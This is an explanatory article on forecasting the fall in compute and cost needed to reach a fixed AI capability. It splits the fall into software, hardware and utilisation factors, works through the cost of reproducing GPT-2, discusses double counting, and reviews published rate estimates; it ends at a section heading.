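# Forecasting how fast the compute needed for a fixed AI capability falls

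## What does it mean for a fixed AI capability to need less compute?

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *Training compute* is the total FLOP used to train a model, and *inference compute* is the FLOP used to run it afterwards.

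The largest training runs have grown enormously since the early 2010s, but the compute needed for any one result has fallen. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a photograph. By 2019 the most efficient design matched AlexNet, a landmark classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training compute. A forecast of compute reduction is an estimate of how many times less compute (or money) the same result will take some years from now.

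### What stays fixed

"The same result" has to be a measurable number. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, so one candidate is the *loss*, their average prediction error on text they have not seen. Another is the score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses "performance" only for hard metrics such as the loss, and "capabilities" for what a model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly with compute, while capabilities may appear abruptly and are more difficult to quantify. In practice, forecasters therefore predict a score that stands in for the capability.

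How fast the compute requirement falls depends on which score defines the capability. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, while the compute needed for a higher accuracy on the same images halved every 17 months. In machine translation, the requirement fell 61-fold in three years, which is a halving every six months. The measured saving also depends on small details of the starting point. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and the other 28 passes raised that to 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped at pass 62, the measured saving would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold.

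Benchmarks can also mislead, because developers can tune a model to do well on a test without making it much more useful elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes in a newsletter post on software progress that this would make the measured rates too high. Developers can also raise their scores by using more inference compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that "reasoning" models gain ability when they run for longer, so a careful definition of a fixed capability also specifies how much inference compute the model may use.

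A measure of training compute has to specify which computation it includes. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a saving of more than thirtyfold, but the saving disappears if BERT's own training is included. Most counts leave out the larger model's training. Laws also differ in what they include. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later rounds of training that refine a model). A recital of the European Union's AI Act, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also counts the generation of synthetic data.

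### A curve that moves to the left

A graph can show training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a factor of ten, and performance on the vertical axis. With a given set of methods, more compute gives better performance, so the points form a rising line. Better software, meaning better algorithms or better training data, moves the line to the left.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old methods score 60 with 10^24 FLOP and 70 with 10^25 FLOP, and that new methods reach 60 with only 2 × 10^23. The horizontal gap between the lines at a score of 60 is a *reduction factor* of 5. The vertical gap measures the same improvement as a gain in score. With 10^24 FLOP, the new methods match the score the old ones would get with 5 × 10^24, which is about 67 on the old methods' line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports progress in both forms, as less compute for a fixed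 capability and as more capability for fixed compute.

The figure of 5 × 10^24 in this example is the run's *effective compute*, which is physical FLOP multiplied by the software reduction factor since a base date. Hernandez and Brown used effective compute to combine hardware, spending and software in one measure. The physical compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency of image classifiers rose 25-fold. They multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They rightly call the estimate speculative, because it applies an efficiency gain measured on image classifiers to systems that played games and processed language.

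The picture also holds only if the old and new lines are parallel. If an improvement saves more at large scale than at small (a *scale-dependent gain*), the reduction factor depends on where along the curve it is measured. "Effective compute" also has a different meaning in economics. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it for the amount of research work that a stock of chips can do by running AI models, which concerns inference compute.

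### From compute to dollars

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe the route from money to performance with two functions. Algorithmic efficiency $f_a$ turns a compute budget $b$, in operations, into performance $p$. Hardware price-performance $f_h$ turns an investment $i$, in dollars, into a compute budget:

$$p = f_a(b), \qquad b = f_h(i), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance takes less investment, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*, and a given investment yields more performance, which they call the *performance effect*. Forecasts for a fixed capability deal with the access effect.

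To turn the framework into something a forecaster can multiply, hold performance at a target. Let $B$ be the FLOP needed to reach the target, $h$ the FLOP that one dollar buys when a chip runs at its peak speed, and $u$ the *utilisation*, the share of peak speed that a training run actually achieves. The cost in dollars is $C = B/(hu)$. Dividing the cost at the start date (0) by the cost at a later date (1) gives

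$$\frac{C_0}{C_1} = \frac{B_0}{B_1} \times \frac{h_1}{h_0} \times \frac{u_1}{u_0},$$

or in words:

**dollar reduction = software factor × hardware price-performance factor × utilisation factor.**

Pilz and colleagues include utilisation in $f_h$. It is a separate factor here because it depends on engineering skill as well as on the chips. Cheaper cloud computing belongs in $h$ because it changes how much compute a dollar buys.

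Researchers also use the identity in reverse, to infer algorithmic progress from the falling price of using language models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) restricts the data to models that anyone may download and host, where competition keeps profit margins thin. It then divides the fall in price by the fall in hardware prices and attributes the remaining factor of about 3 a year to algorithms.

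Only the software factor changes the FLOP requirement. A chip that delivers twice as many operations per dollar halves the cost but leaves $B$ unchanged, and better utilisation also lowers the cost without changing $B$. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they are predicting FLOP or dollars. "Ten times cheaper by 2029" could mean ten times fewer FLOP, or three times fewer FLOP on hardware that is a little over three times cheaper, and these imply different amounts of software progress.

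The AI Act mixes two resources, FLOP and money. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission must amend the threshold when necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms lower the FLOP that a dangerous model needs, while more efficient hardware only lets more people afford 10^25 FLOP.

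### Rates, logarithms and intervals

Researchers report the speed of the fall in several units. The *annual factor* is the factor by which the requirement falls in one year. The *halving time* is the number of months the requirement takes to halve, and a halving time of $H$ months gives an annual factor of $2^{12/H}$. For example, a halving time of 8 months means 12/8 = 1.5 halvings a year, which gives an annual factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.83. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, or one unit of base-10 logarithm.

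| Halving time | Annual factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× | 0.15 | 2.8× |
| 16 months | 1.68× | 0.23 | 4.8× |
| 12 months | 2× | 0.30 | 8× |
| 9 months | 2.52× | 0.40 | 16× |
| 8 months | 2.83× | 0.45 | 23× |
| 7.6 months | 3× | 0.48 | 27× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 1.00 | 1,000× |

The third column is the easiest to calculate with, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Factors that multiply in the identity add when expressed in orders of magnitude, and the total change over several years at a constant rate is the yearly figure times the number of years.

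Figures collected by Pilz and colleagues allow a rough check. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a fall by a factor of about 200 in four years, or 0.58 orders of magnitude a year. Over the same period, the FLOP needed for that accuracy halved every nine months (0.40 orders of magnitude a year), and hardware price-performance doubled about every two years (0.15). These two rates add up to 0.55, which leaves very little of the fall in cost to be explained by utilisation and other factors.

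The agreement is partly luck, since the three trends cover different periods. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in DAWNBench, a public contest, cut the price of reaching a set accuracy 184-fold in less than a year, whereas four years of better methods had cut the FLOP needed for almost the same accuracy only tenfold. They attribute a notable part of such price falls to cheaper cloud services and better utilisation.

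None of these rates is known exactly, so a forecaster gives a range of values with probabilities attached. The outcome has a one-in-ten chance of falling below the forecast's *10th percentile* and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding its 90th percentile. The range between the two is the *80% interval*. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the true value much less than 80% of the time has been overconfident.

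Epoch AI's post gives a best guess for software progress of around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The interval is symmetric in orders of magnitude, running from 0.3 to 1.7 around a best guess of 1.0, even though 50 is much further from 10 than 2 is. Ranges for multipliers often have this shape because an estimate is about as likely to be five times too high as five times too low. If the rate is constant and only its value is uncertain, the best guess after two years is 100×, with an interval from 4× to 2,500×. Combining several uncertain factors takes more care, because they are seldom all at their low ends together.

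### Catching up and moving the frontier

People use "algorithmic progress" for two quantities. *Catch-up progress* is the fall in compute needed to repeat something a model has already done. *Progress at the frontier* is the amount by which better software raises what the largest training runs can achieve. A fixed-capability forecast is about catch-up progress. It starts from a score that some model has reached with a known or estimated amount of compute, and predicts the least compute that will be needed to reach the same score later.

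Catch-up is easier to observe than progress at the frontier. Researchers wait for new models to reach the old score and record how much compute each one used. Measuring progress at the frontier requires a comparison with models that nobody trained. Hernandez and Brown ask how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 to the abilities of 2018, with more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". Researchers have to estimate this by extrapolating from smaller models.

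The compute needed to match an existing capability can fall faster or slower than the compute needed to advance the frontier. Distillation speeds up catch-up because a smaller model can be trained on the outputs of a larger one that already exists. It helps much less at the frontier. Epoch AI observes that a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP cannot use distillation to surpass that model's abilities with another 10^25. But the biggest savings may come before a capability exists. Hernandez and Brown suggest that DQN, an older game-playing method, could easily have needed a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at Go, to reach the same strength. A catch-up record that begins with AlphaGo leaves out this possible saving.

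Catch-up rates also depend on how efficiently the first model used compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around five times less training compute. If that reduction repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year. Epoch AI doubts that the gap reflects software progress. Grok 4 probably used more compute than the methods available at the time required.

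Different users need different versions of these forecasts. Lawmakers who set thresholds in FLOP need the software factor alone. If a model is exactly at the EU's threshold today, an equally capable one will need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in three years if the requirement falls 3× a year, and 10^22 if it falls 10× a year. Barnett, who cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year, concludes that a threshold meant to stop dangerous models must come down as the requirement falls. California's SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. Anyone estimating how soon a capability will spread needs the dollar version. If budgets stay constant, a group with a hundredth of the leader's money reaches the same capability about 3.3 years later if costs fall fourfold a year, and two years later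 if they fall tenfold. People forecasting when future capabilities will arrive need the rate of progress at the frontier, but often have to use a catch-up rate instead. Tadepalli, who models whether AI research could accelerate itself, takes his efficiency rate from studies of fixed tasks, and finds that learning its true value would resolve 45% of the uncertainty in his answer, more than all his other inputs together.

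## Which part of a falling training cost is hardware, and which is software?

If the same training result costs a tenth as much a few years later, a forecaster has to work out how much of the saving came from each of hardware price-performance, software and utilisation, because the total cost doesn't separate them. Researchers know the hardware factor best, because chips have published speeds and prices.

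### How much more compute a dollar buys each year

Most AI training runs on GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics, or on purpose-built chips such as Google's TPUs. In *Trends in GPU price-performance*, Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the FLOP per second a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 1.33× a year. The rate was slightly higher for GPUs popular with machine-learning researchers (1.40× a year) and slightly lower for the best GPUs available at each date (1.26×). Forecasters often round these rates to 1.3× a year, but there is some uncertainty in the estimates. For one subset of 91 GPUs, the doubling time was 2.30 years, with a 95% interval of 1.69 to 3.62 years (1.51× to 1.21× a year).

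A newer analysis gives a higher rate. Epoch AI weighted each AI chip by how much buyers spent on it in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and found that performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Most of that rise came from Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The estimate also depends on the method, since comparing just the first and last quarters gives a rise of about 40% a year. The interval reflects how much the twelve quarters scatter around the fitted line, so it does not allow for the next generation arriving late or costing more.

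Over three years, a hardware rate of 1.3× a year compounds to 2.2×, and a rate of 1.49× compounds to 3.3×. That disagreement is small compared with the gap between software rates of 3× and 10× a year.

### Buying, amortising and renting

"FLOP per dollar" depends on which costs a researcher includes. The simplest measure, used in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), takes the chip's purchase price and leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series also covers the chip and its card but not the server.

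A chip outlasts a single training run, however, so researchers who want the cost of one run *amortise* the chip's price, charging the run only for the part of the chip's working life that it uses. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) multiplies the hours of chip time by a depreciated hardware cost, adds 23% for networking, and then adds the cost of energy. It finds that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew by a factor of 2.4 each year from 2016, because developers increased the size of their runs much faster than chips got cheaper.

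The third measure is the rental price that a cloud company charges per hour. It includes the owner's electricity, buildings, idle time and profit, and it moves with supply and demand. The gap between the measures is large. The H100, an Nvidia chip that was the standard for AI training in 2023 and 2024, sold for about $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Spread evenly over an illustrative life of four years, that is $0.74 an hour. Renters pay several times more:

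| Basis | Price of one H100 for an hour |
|---|---|
| Purchase price spread over four years | $0.74 |
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 |
| Lambda list price, October 2026 | $3.99 |
| Amazon on-demand price, October 2026 | $6.88 |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis, in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), and the last two from IntuitionLabs' survey of price lists. The highest price is nine times the lowest for the same chip. Epoch AI, in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, warns of a similar gap between what a technology company pays for its own compute and what it charges customers. A forecast should use the same kind of price at both dates, because comparing an on-demand price in 2019 with a long-contract price in 2026 would count a volume discount as better hardware.

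The rental price of an existing chip can also rise, which a series of purchase prices misses. The one-year contract price of an H100 rose 38% in the five months to March 2026. For a renter who stayed with that chip, the increase undid about fifteen months of progress at 1.3× a year. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which has an interest in the subject because it sells data on this market and helps AI laboratories find chips to rent, but later list prices also rose. IntuitionLabs found that Lambda, a cloud company, had raised its H100 price from $2.99 in 2025 to $3.99 by October 2026, and that Amazon's price for reserved blocks of H100 time rose 15% between August and October.

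Part of the cause was a shortage of memory chips. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common kinds of memory in the first quarter of 2026 to be about four and five times what they had been a year earlier. Server makers then raised the prices of AI servers by more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new installations, which reduced the supply of chips to rent.

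This doesn't show that the long-run trend has ended. Months earlier, many market observers had expected H100 rents to fall steeply as Blackwell chips arrived, and new supply could still bring rents down. But a forecast for the next year or two should allow for FLOP per rented dollar staying flat or falling, even if its longer-run central estimate stays near 1.3× a year.

### GPT-2 for $73

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 is a well-documented example of how hard it is to separate hardware from software. GPT-2 was OpenAI's largest language model in 2019, with 1.5 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, beat its score with nanochat, a small open-source training program. His *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) puts the original training cost at about $43,000 and his own at $73. The cost therefore fell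 about 600× in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

Karpathy calculates both totals from training time and hourly price. In 2019, training took 32 TPUs 168 hours at $8 each per hour, which cost $43,008. In 2026, it takes 3.04 hours on a server with eight H100s, at about $24 an hour for the server.

Karpathy calls the 32 TPUs "chips", but they were devices, each with four chips and eight cores (TechTarget, 2019). Google Cloud charged $8 an hour for a whole TPU v3 device. Synced (2019) supports this reading, since it gave the cost of training GPT-2 as $256 an hour for 256 cores, which is exactly 32 devices at $8. The wrong word therefore doesn't change the $43,000 figure. An early estimate in an *Ask HN* thread by sharemywin made a similar mistake, multiplying $8 by 256 to get $2,048 an hour.

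The other inputs are less certain. OpenAI did not publish the training time, and Karpathy takes the 168 hours from a Reddit thread and a model's documentation page. Google also rented the same devices for $2.40 an hour to customers who accepted interruptions, which would have made the bill about $12,900. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, single devices have no direct network link to one another, so $8 was not quite the price of the connected cluster that a large training run would use.

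The $73 figure is also uncertain, because it depends on the hourly price used. The same 3.04 hours would have cost $41 at the one-year contract price of October 2025, $97 at Lambda's list price a year later and $167 at Amazon's on-demand price. From $43,000, these are reductions of about 1,040×, 440× and 260×. The 3.04 hours also cover only the training steps of one successful run, not evaluation or the many earlier experiments.

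Whether a training run beats GPT-2 depends partly on chance. The score to beat is GPT-2's 0.2565 on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy ran one later version seven times with identical settings and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268, with three runs falling short of GPT-2.

### Dividing the 600

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a possible split of the 600×:

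| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisations | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

The hardware factor is 1.3× a year compounded over seven years. "Learning algorithms" covers changes to the model's design and to the rule that adjusts its parameters. "Optimisations" make a particular computation run faster on particular chips. An example is FlashAttention, which reduces the time a chip spends moving data. The data factor reflects replacing GPT-2's training data, which came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with a carefully filtered collection of educational text.

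Byrnes presents the split as an illustration and says he did not check it in detail. He chose factors that multiply to a total he already knew, so their matching that total is not evidence for any one of them. Nanochat's own records and the identity for dollar reduction allow a somewhat better split.

The January run used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP in 10,949 seconds on eight H100s, or 494 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) per chip. The relevant peak speed, as explained below, is about 990 TFLOP/s, so utilisation was about 50%. For 2019, Tom's Hardware gives 420 TFLOP/s for a TPU v3. This figure is again for a whole device, since the previous version was rated at 180 TFLOP/s and a cluster of 64 such devices at 11,500, about 64 times 180. At peak speed, one dollar an hour therefore bought 52.5 TFLOP/s in 2019 and 330 TFLOP/s in January 2026. The hardware factor is 6.3, close to Byrnes's 6.

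The rest depends on a number OpenAI never released: how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 FLOP per parameter per *token*, a token being a word or part of a word. GPT-2's text came to roughly 10.7 billion tokens. Epoch AI's database of models treats 12 passes through the text as the most credible number, but puts the average over all the plausible values nearer 20. The two assumptions give different splits:

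| | 12 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's training compute | 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| GPT-2's utilisation | 14% | 24% |
| Software factor (fewer FLOP) | 27 | 44 |
| Utilisation factor | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Hardware factor | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Product | about 590 | about 590 |

If GPT-2 was trained for more passes, it used more FLOP in the same 168 hours, so the software factor is higher and the utilisation factor is lower by the same proportion. The training cost is the same either way, so it can't be used to separate the two factors. In these terms, Byrnes's split has a software factor of 40 (5 × 8) and a utilisation factor of 2.5, close to the column for 20 passes.

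A utilisation of 14% or even 24% looks low, since developers commonly reported around 40% for large training runs a few years later. GPT-2 would have reached 40% only if it had gone through its training text more than 30 times. It may have done so, OpenAI's early code may have been slow, or the 168-hour figure may be wrong. Any software rate estimated from this case depends on one of these guesses.

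The division between algorithms and data is even less certain. Hans Gundlach, who co-wrote *The Price of Progress*, thinks better text alone saved about 2× to 4× over this period. GPT-2 was trained on a small dataset repeated many times, whereas recent copies are trained on each document once, and he attributes much of the remaining gain to this better use of data. But nanochat's later records show that changing the text can matter a lot. When Karpathy switched to a different public dataset in March 2026, training time fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, though several earlier switches had made results worse. He changed some other settings in the same run, so the new data doesn't account for all of the 1.4× speedup.

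### The same sum for 2019 to 2024

Gundlach tried a similar calculation over a shorter period. In 2024 Karpathy had already reproduced GPT-2 once, for $672, by running one server with eight H100s for 24 hours at $28 an hour (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). Gundlach starts from an original cost of $50,000, the top of his range of $43,000 to $50,000. He divides by about 10 for cheaper hardware and by about 3 for fewer FLOP, which leaves about $1,670. He puts the remaining gap between that and the actual $672 at roughly 2.25×, and attributes it to better utilisation and other gains that do not reduce FLOP.

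His rounded figures give 2.5 ($1,670 divided by $672), not 2.25. Replacing the hardware factor of 10 with 11, the value in his more detailed calculation, gives 2.25. Starting from $43,000 instead would give 1.9.

A larger problem lies in the 11 itself. Gundlach compares the TPU's 420 TFLOP/s at $8 an hour with 1,979 TFLOP/s for an H100 at $3.44 an hour. NVIDIA's specification table does list 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, but with an asterisk, and the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that such figures assume *sparsity*. This is a mode in which the chip skips part of the work because some of the numbers are zero in a set pattern. Ordinary training does not use it, and without it the speed is half as high, or about 990 TFLOP/s. (The H100 does reach 1,979 TFLOP/s without sparsity in 8-bit arithmetic, but that is not a like-for-like comparison either.)

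With the dense 16-bit speed, the hardware factor falls from 11 to 5.5 and the residual doubles:

| Original cost | Residual with 1,979 TFLOP/s | Residual with 990 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| $43,000 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| $50,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

This correction also affects the number of passes. Gundlach assumes that GPT-2 went through its text 10 times, and rejects 20 because it would push the residual below 1, which would mean engineers had become worse at using their chips. At the dense speed, 20 passes leave a residual of about 2, which is plausible. He warns that the prices and the number of passes could each be wrong by up to a factor of four. He also says the residual could be anything from negligible to fairly large, but the correction makes a negligible residual less likely.

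Karpathy's two efforts both used a server with eight H100s, so comparing them holds the hardware fixed. Between 2024 and January 2026, the training time fell from 24 hours to 3.04, a factor of 7.9, while the hourly price fell by a factor of only 1.17. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from software and utilisation. The comparison is imperfect because the 2024 model had to match GPT-2 on only one benchmark, while the 2026 model had to match it on 22.

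### Three ways to count a gain twice

Errors in the inputs shift credit between factors without changing their product, but double counting inflates the product. Double counting usually happens when a forecaster combines a hardware rate from one study with a software rate from another, and both rates include the same gain.

**Smaller number formats.** A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets the chip process more numbers per second. The H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is twice its 16-bit speed. A company might buy chips that support a smaller format, and its engineers might adapt the training method so that the model performs almost as well. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, this cuts the price by a factor of 1.3. The engineers may call the saving algorithmic progress, while an analyst who reads the new chip's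 specifications calls it better hardware. Anyone who multiplies the engineers' estimate by the analyst's would count the same saving twice.

The theoretical gain can also be much larger than the real one. When Karpathy switched most of nanochat's arithmetic from 16 to 8 bits, the peak speed doubled but the training time fell by only 4.3%. Each step was faster, but the model learned slightly less from it.

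The remedy is to use one number format for peak speed at both dates. If the standard is dense 16-bit arithmetic, any saving from 8-bit training appears only as higher utilisation, which can then exceed 100%. This convention fits the available hardware trends fairly well. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations with half the bits shows no improvement. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measures growth in 16-bit speed (36% a year) and treats the gains from newer formats as additional. But if a hardware trend already includes gains from smaller formats, the forecaster has to measure utilisation against the peak speed of the format in use.

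Byrnes gives an example in which a company trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The chips now spend more time waiting for data from one another, so utilisation drops to 40%. After months of work, engineers bring it back to 60%, and they might reasonably report a 1.5× speedup. But if the company doubled its number of chips, its overall computing speed has also only doubled, because utilisation is back where it started. An analyst who multiplies the doubling by the engineers' 1.5 gets 3, which is too high.

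Utilisation should be compared only between the start and end dates. In the example the utilisation factor is 60/60, or 1. Published figures suggest that 1 is a sensible default for large runs. A commenter on Byrnes's post lists utilisation of 30% for a run on one chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025, with a high of 55% for another system in 2024. The commenter used an AI model to draft most of the list, so the individual numbers need checking, but a range of less than twofold over six years is hard to reconcile with rapid growth in utilisation. The default is less suited to small runs such as nanochat, which fits on one server and so avoids the communication between machines that slows a large cluster. That may explain part of nanochat's gain over GPT-2.

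Byrnes suspects that both errors inflate a well-known estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic gains had reached about 4× a year. Amodei's description explicitly includes running models more efficiently on the underlying hardware. Byrnes bases his suspicion on only a short passage, and he notes that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei knows the subject as well as almost anyone.

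Some training data is useful only with a particular training method. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Another commenter on Byrnes's post points out that these problem collections would have been useless before somebody invented the method. It makes little sense to ask whether the data or the method caused more of the improvement.

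Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a certain score takes the following amounts of compute:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 12 | 12 |
| New method | 6 | 2 |

Together the changes reduce the requirement from 12 to 2, a factor of 6. A study that compares the methods using only the new data finds a gain of 6 (from 12 to 2). A study that compares the data using only the new method finds a gain of 3 (from 6 to 2). Both studies are correct, but multiplying their gains gives 18, three times the true reduction.

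The simplest solution is to treat the method and its data as one software factor. A forecaster who needs separate factors should add the two in a fixed order and measure each change on top of the last. The total is 6 in either order, but it splits into 2 × 3 if the method is added first and 1 × 6 if the data is added first. Changes to a model's design can interact in the same way. Byrnes cites experiments in which undoing one modern component of a language model did more harm than undoing the whole package of components at once. Adding up the results of one-at-a-time tests can therefore give a misleading total.

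### Gains that run out

A gain may not continue even if a forecaster has counted it correctly. Byrnes argues that optimisations have a ceiling. For a fixed model, training method and set of chips, he thinks they might yield 20× over a careless first version and perhaps another 3× over a version that engineers have already worked on for some months. He does not believe they can keep giving 10× every two years, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a number cannot take up less than one bit.

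Nanochat runs at 50% utilisation, so perfect use of the chips would save only another factor of 2. The optimisation factor of 2.5 from the past seven years can't repeat over the next seven in the same number format, because utilisation would have to reach 125%. Smaller formats provide some extra room. Going from 16 bits to 1 bit takes four halvings, which would add at most a factor of 16 if each one doubled the speed without harming the model. Nanochat gained 4.3% from its first halving, which suggests that the practical limit is far lower.

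Some commenters think Byrnes's numbers for past optimisations are too high. One argues that FlashAttention speeds up only part of the computation, and doubts that optimisations gave a 10× gain in the GPT-2 case unless the original run was very inefficient. If they are right, the case for a ceiling is stronger, because these gains were modest even when there was more waste to remove.

The ceiling applies to a fixed setup, but the setup keeps changing. New chips and larger clusters bring new inefficiencies, which engineers then remove. Byrnes compares this to the Red Queen's race, in which you have to run as fast as you can to stay in the same place. The work is valuable, and some of it makes previously impractical things possible. Early language models, for example, could not handle long documents without their utilisation falling almost to zero. But in a record of costs over time, most of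 this work shows up as utilisation that did not get worse.

A forecast should treat utilisation as a bounded factor rather than an annual rate. A forecaster who starts from 40% might allow for 30% to 60% at the end date, a factor of 0.75 to 1.5. The range should extend below 1 because utilisation could fall if engineers don't keep up with larger clusters or unfamiliar chips.

Excluding Byrnes's 2.5× for optimisations matters more the further ahead a forecast looks. The full 600× reduction is equivalent to 2.49× a year, and the remaining 240× to 2.19× a year. Over three years, the full rate gives a 15× reduction. The lower rate gives 10×, or up to 21× if utilisation also rises from 50% to 100%, so the full rate's forecast is still within the possible range. Over ten years, the full rate gives 9,300×, while the lower rate gives 2,500×, or at most 5,000× with 100% utilisation, so the full rate's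 forecast would require gains that the chips cannot deliver at that number format.

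## What do records of past models say about the rate of software progress?

Most estimates of the rate of software progress come from records of past models. A usable record has a training compute figure, a performance score and a release date. Developers improved their software and enlarged their training runs at the same time, so researchers cannot read the effect of each directly from the data. Published central estimates range from under 2× to nearly 60× a year, partly because researchers separate the two effects differently and partly because they measure different things.

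### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold over seven years, or about 1.7× a year. Their method of retraining 15 open-source models is transparent, but the result applies to only one accuracy level.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted an equation relating compute, data and date to performance across many image classifiers, which avoided having to choose one performance level. They estimated that the compute requirement halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. That is a 2.5× fall per year, with a range from 1.4× to 8×, which includes Hernandez and Brown's lower rate. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, more than 75% of the progress came from using compute more effectively and the rest from better use of data.

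Fitting an equation also has drawbacks. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the method in effect averages over performance levels, needs a lot of data, and assumes a mathematical form that is unlikely to be exactly right. All three drawbacks apply to the best-known estimate for language models.

### A halving time from 231 language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results from about 200 papers and tested another 25 models. They kept roughly 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the publication date and the loss. The loss came from standard tests on two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of newspaper text.

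Their starting point is a *scaling law*, an equation that predicts the loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow, at speeds set by the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To represent progress, Ho and colleagues let both terms also shrink with the calendar. A model with $N$ parameters published $t$ years after a base date behaves like an older model with more parameters, and its $D$ tokens do the work of a larger dataset. They also dropped $E$, which their data could not pin down:

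$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}t}.$$

The coefficient $\beta_{\text{year}}$ measures how much the data term falls in a year with the dataset held fixed, and $\beta$ measures how much it falls when the dataset grows. Their ratio therefore converts a year of progress into an equivalent increase in data. The same holds for parameters. Because training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth rates add:

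$$\ln(\text{annual factor}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{year}}}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta_{\text{year}}}{\beta}.$$

The fitted values are 0.004/0.068, or about 0.06, for parameters and 0.036/0.040, or 0.90, for data, which add up to 0.96. That gives an annual factor of $e^{0.96}$, about 2.6, and a halving time of 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months (2.7× a year) differs slightly because it is the median of many refits rather than a single calculation.

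Nearly all the progress in this sum comes from the data term, but the split is unreliable. The 95% intervals for both yearly coefficients include zero. Refits that raise one coefficient tend to lower the other, so the total varies much less than either part. The method also can't distinguish better text from better use of the same text, so it measures software progress as a whole.

### How the interval was made

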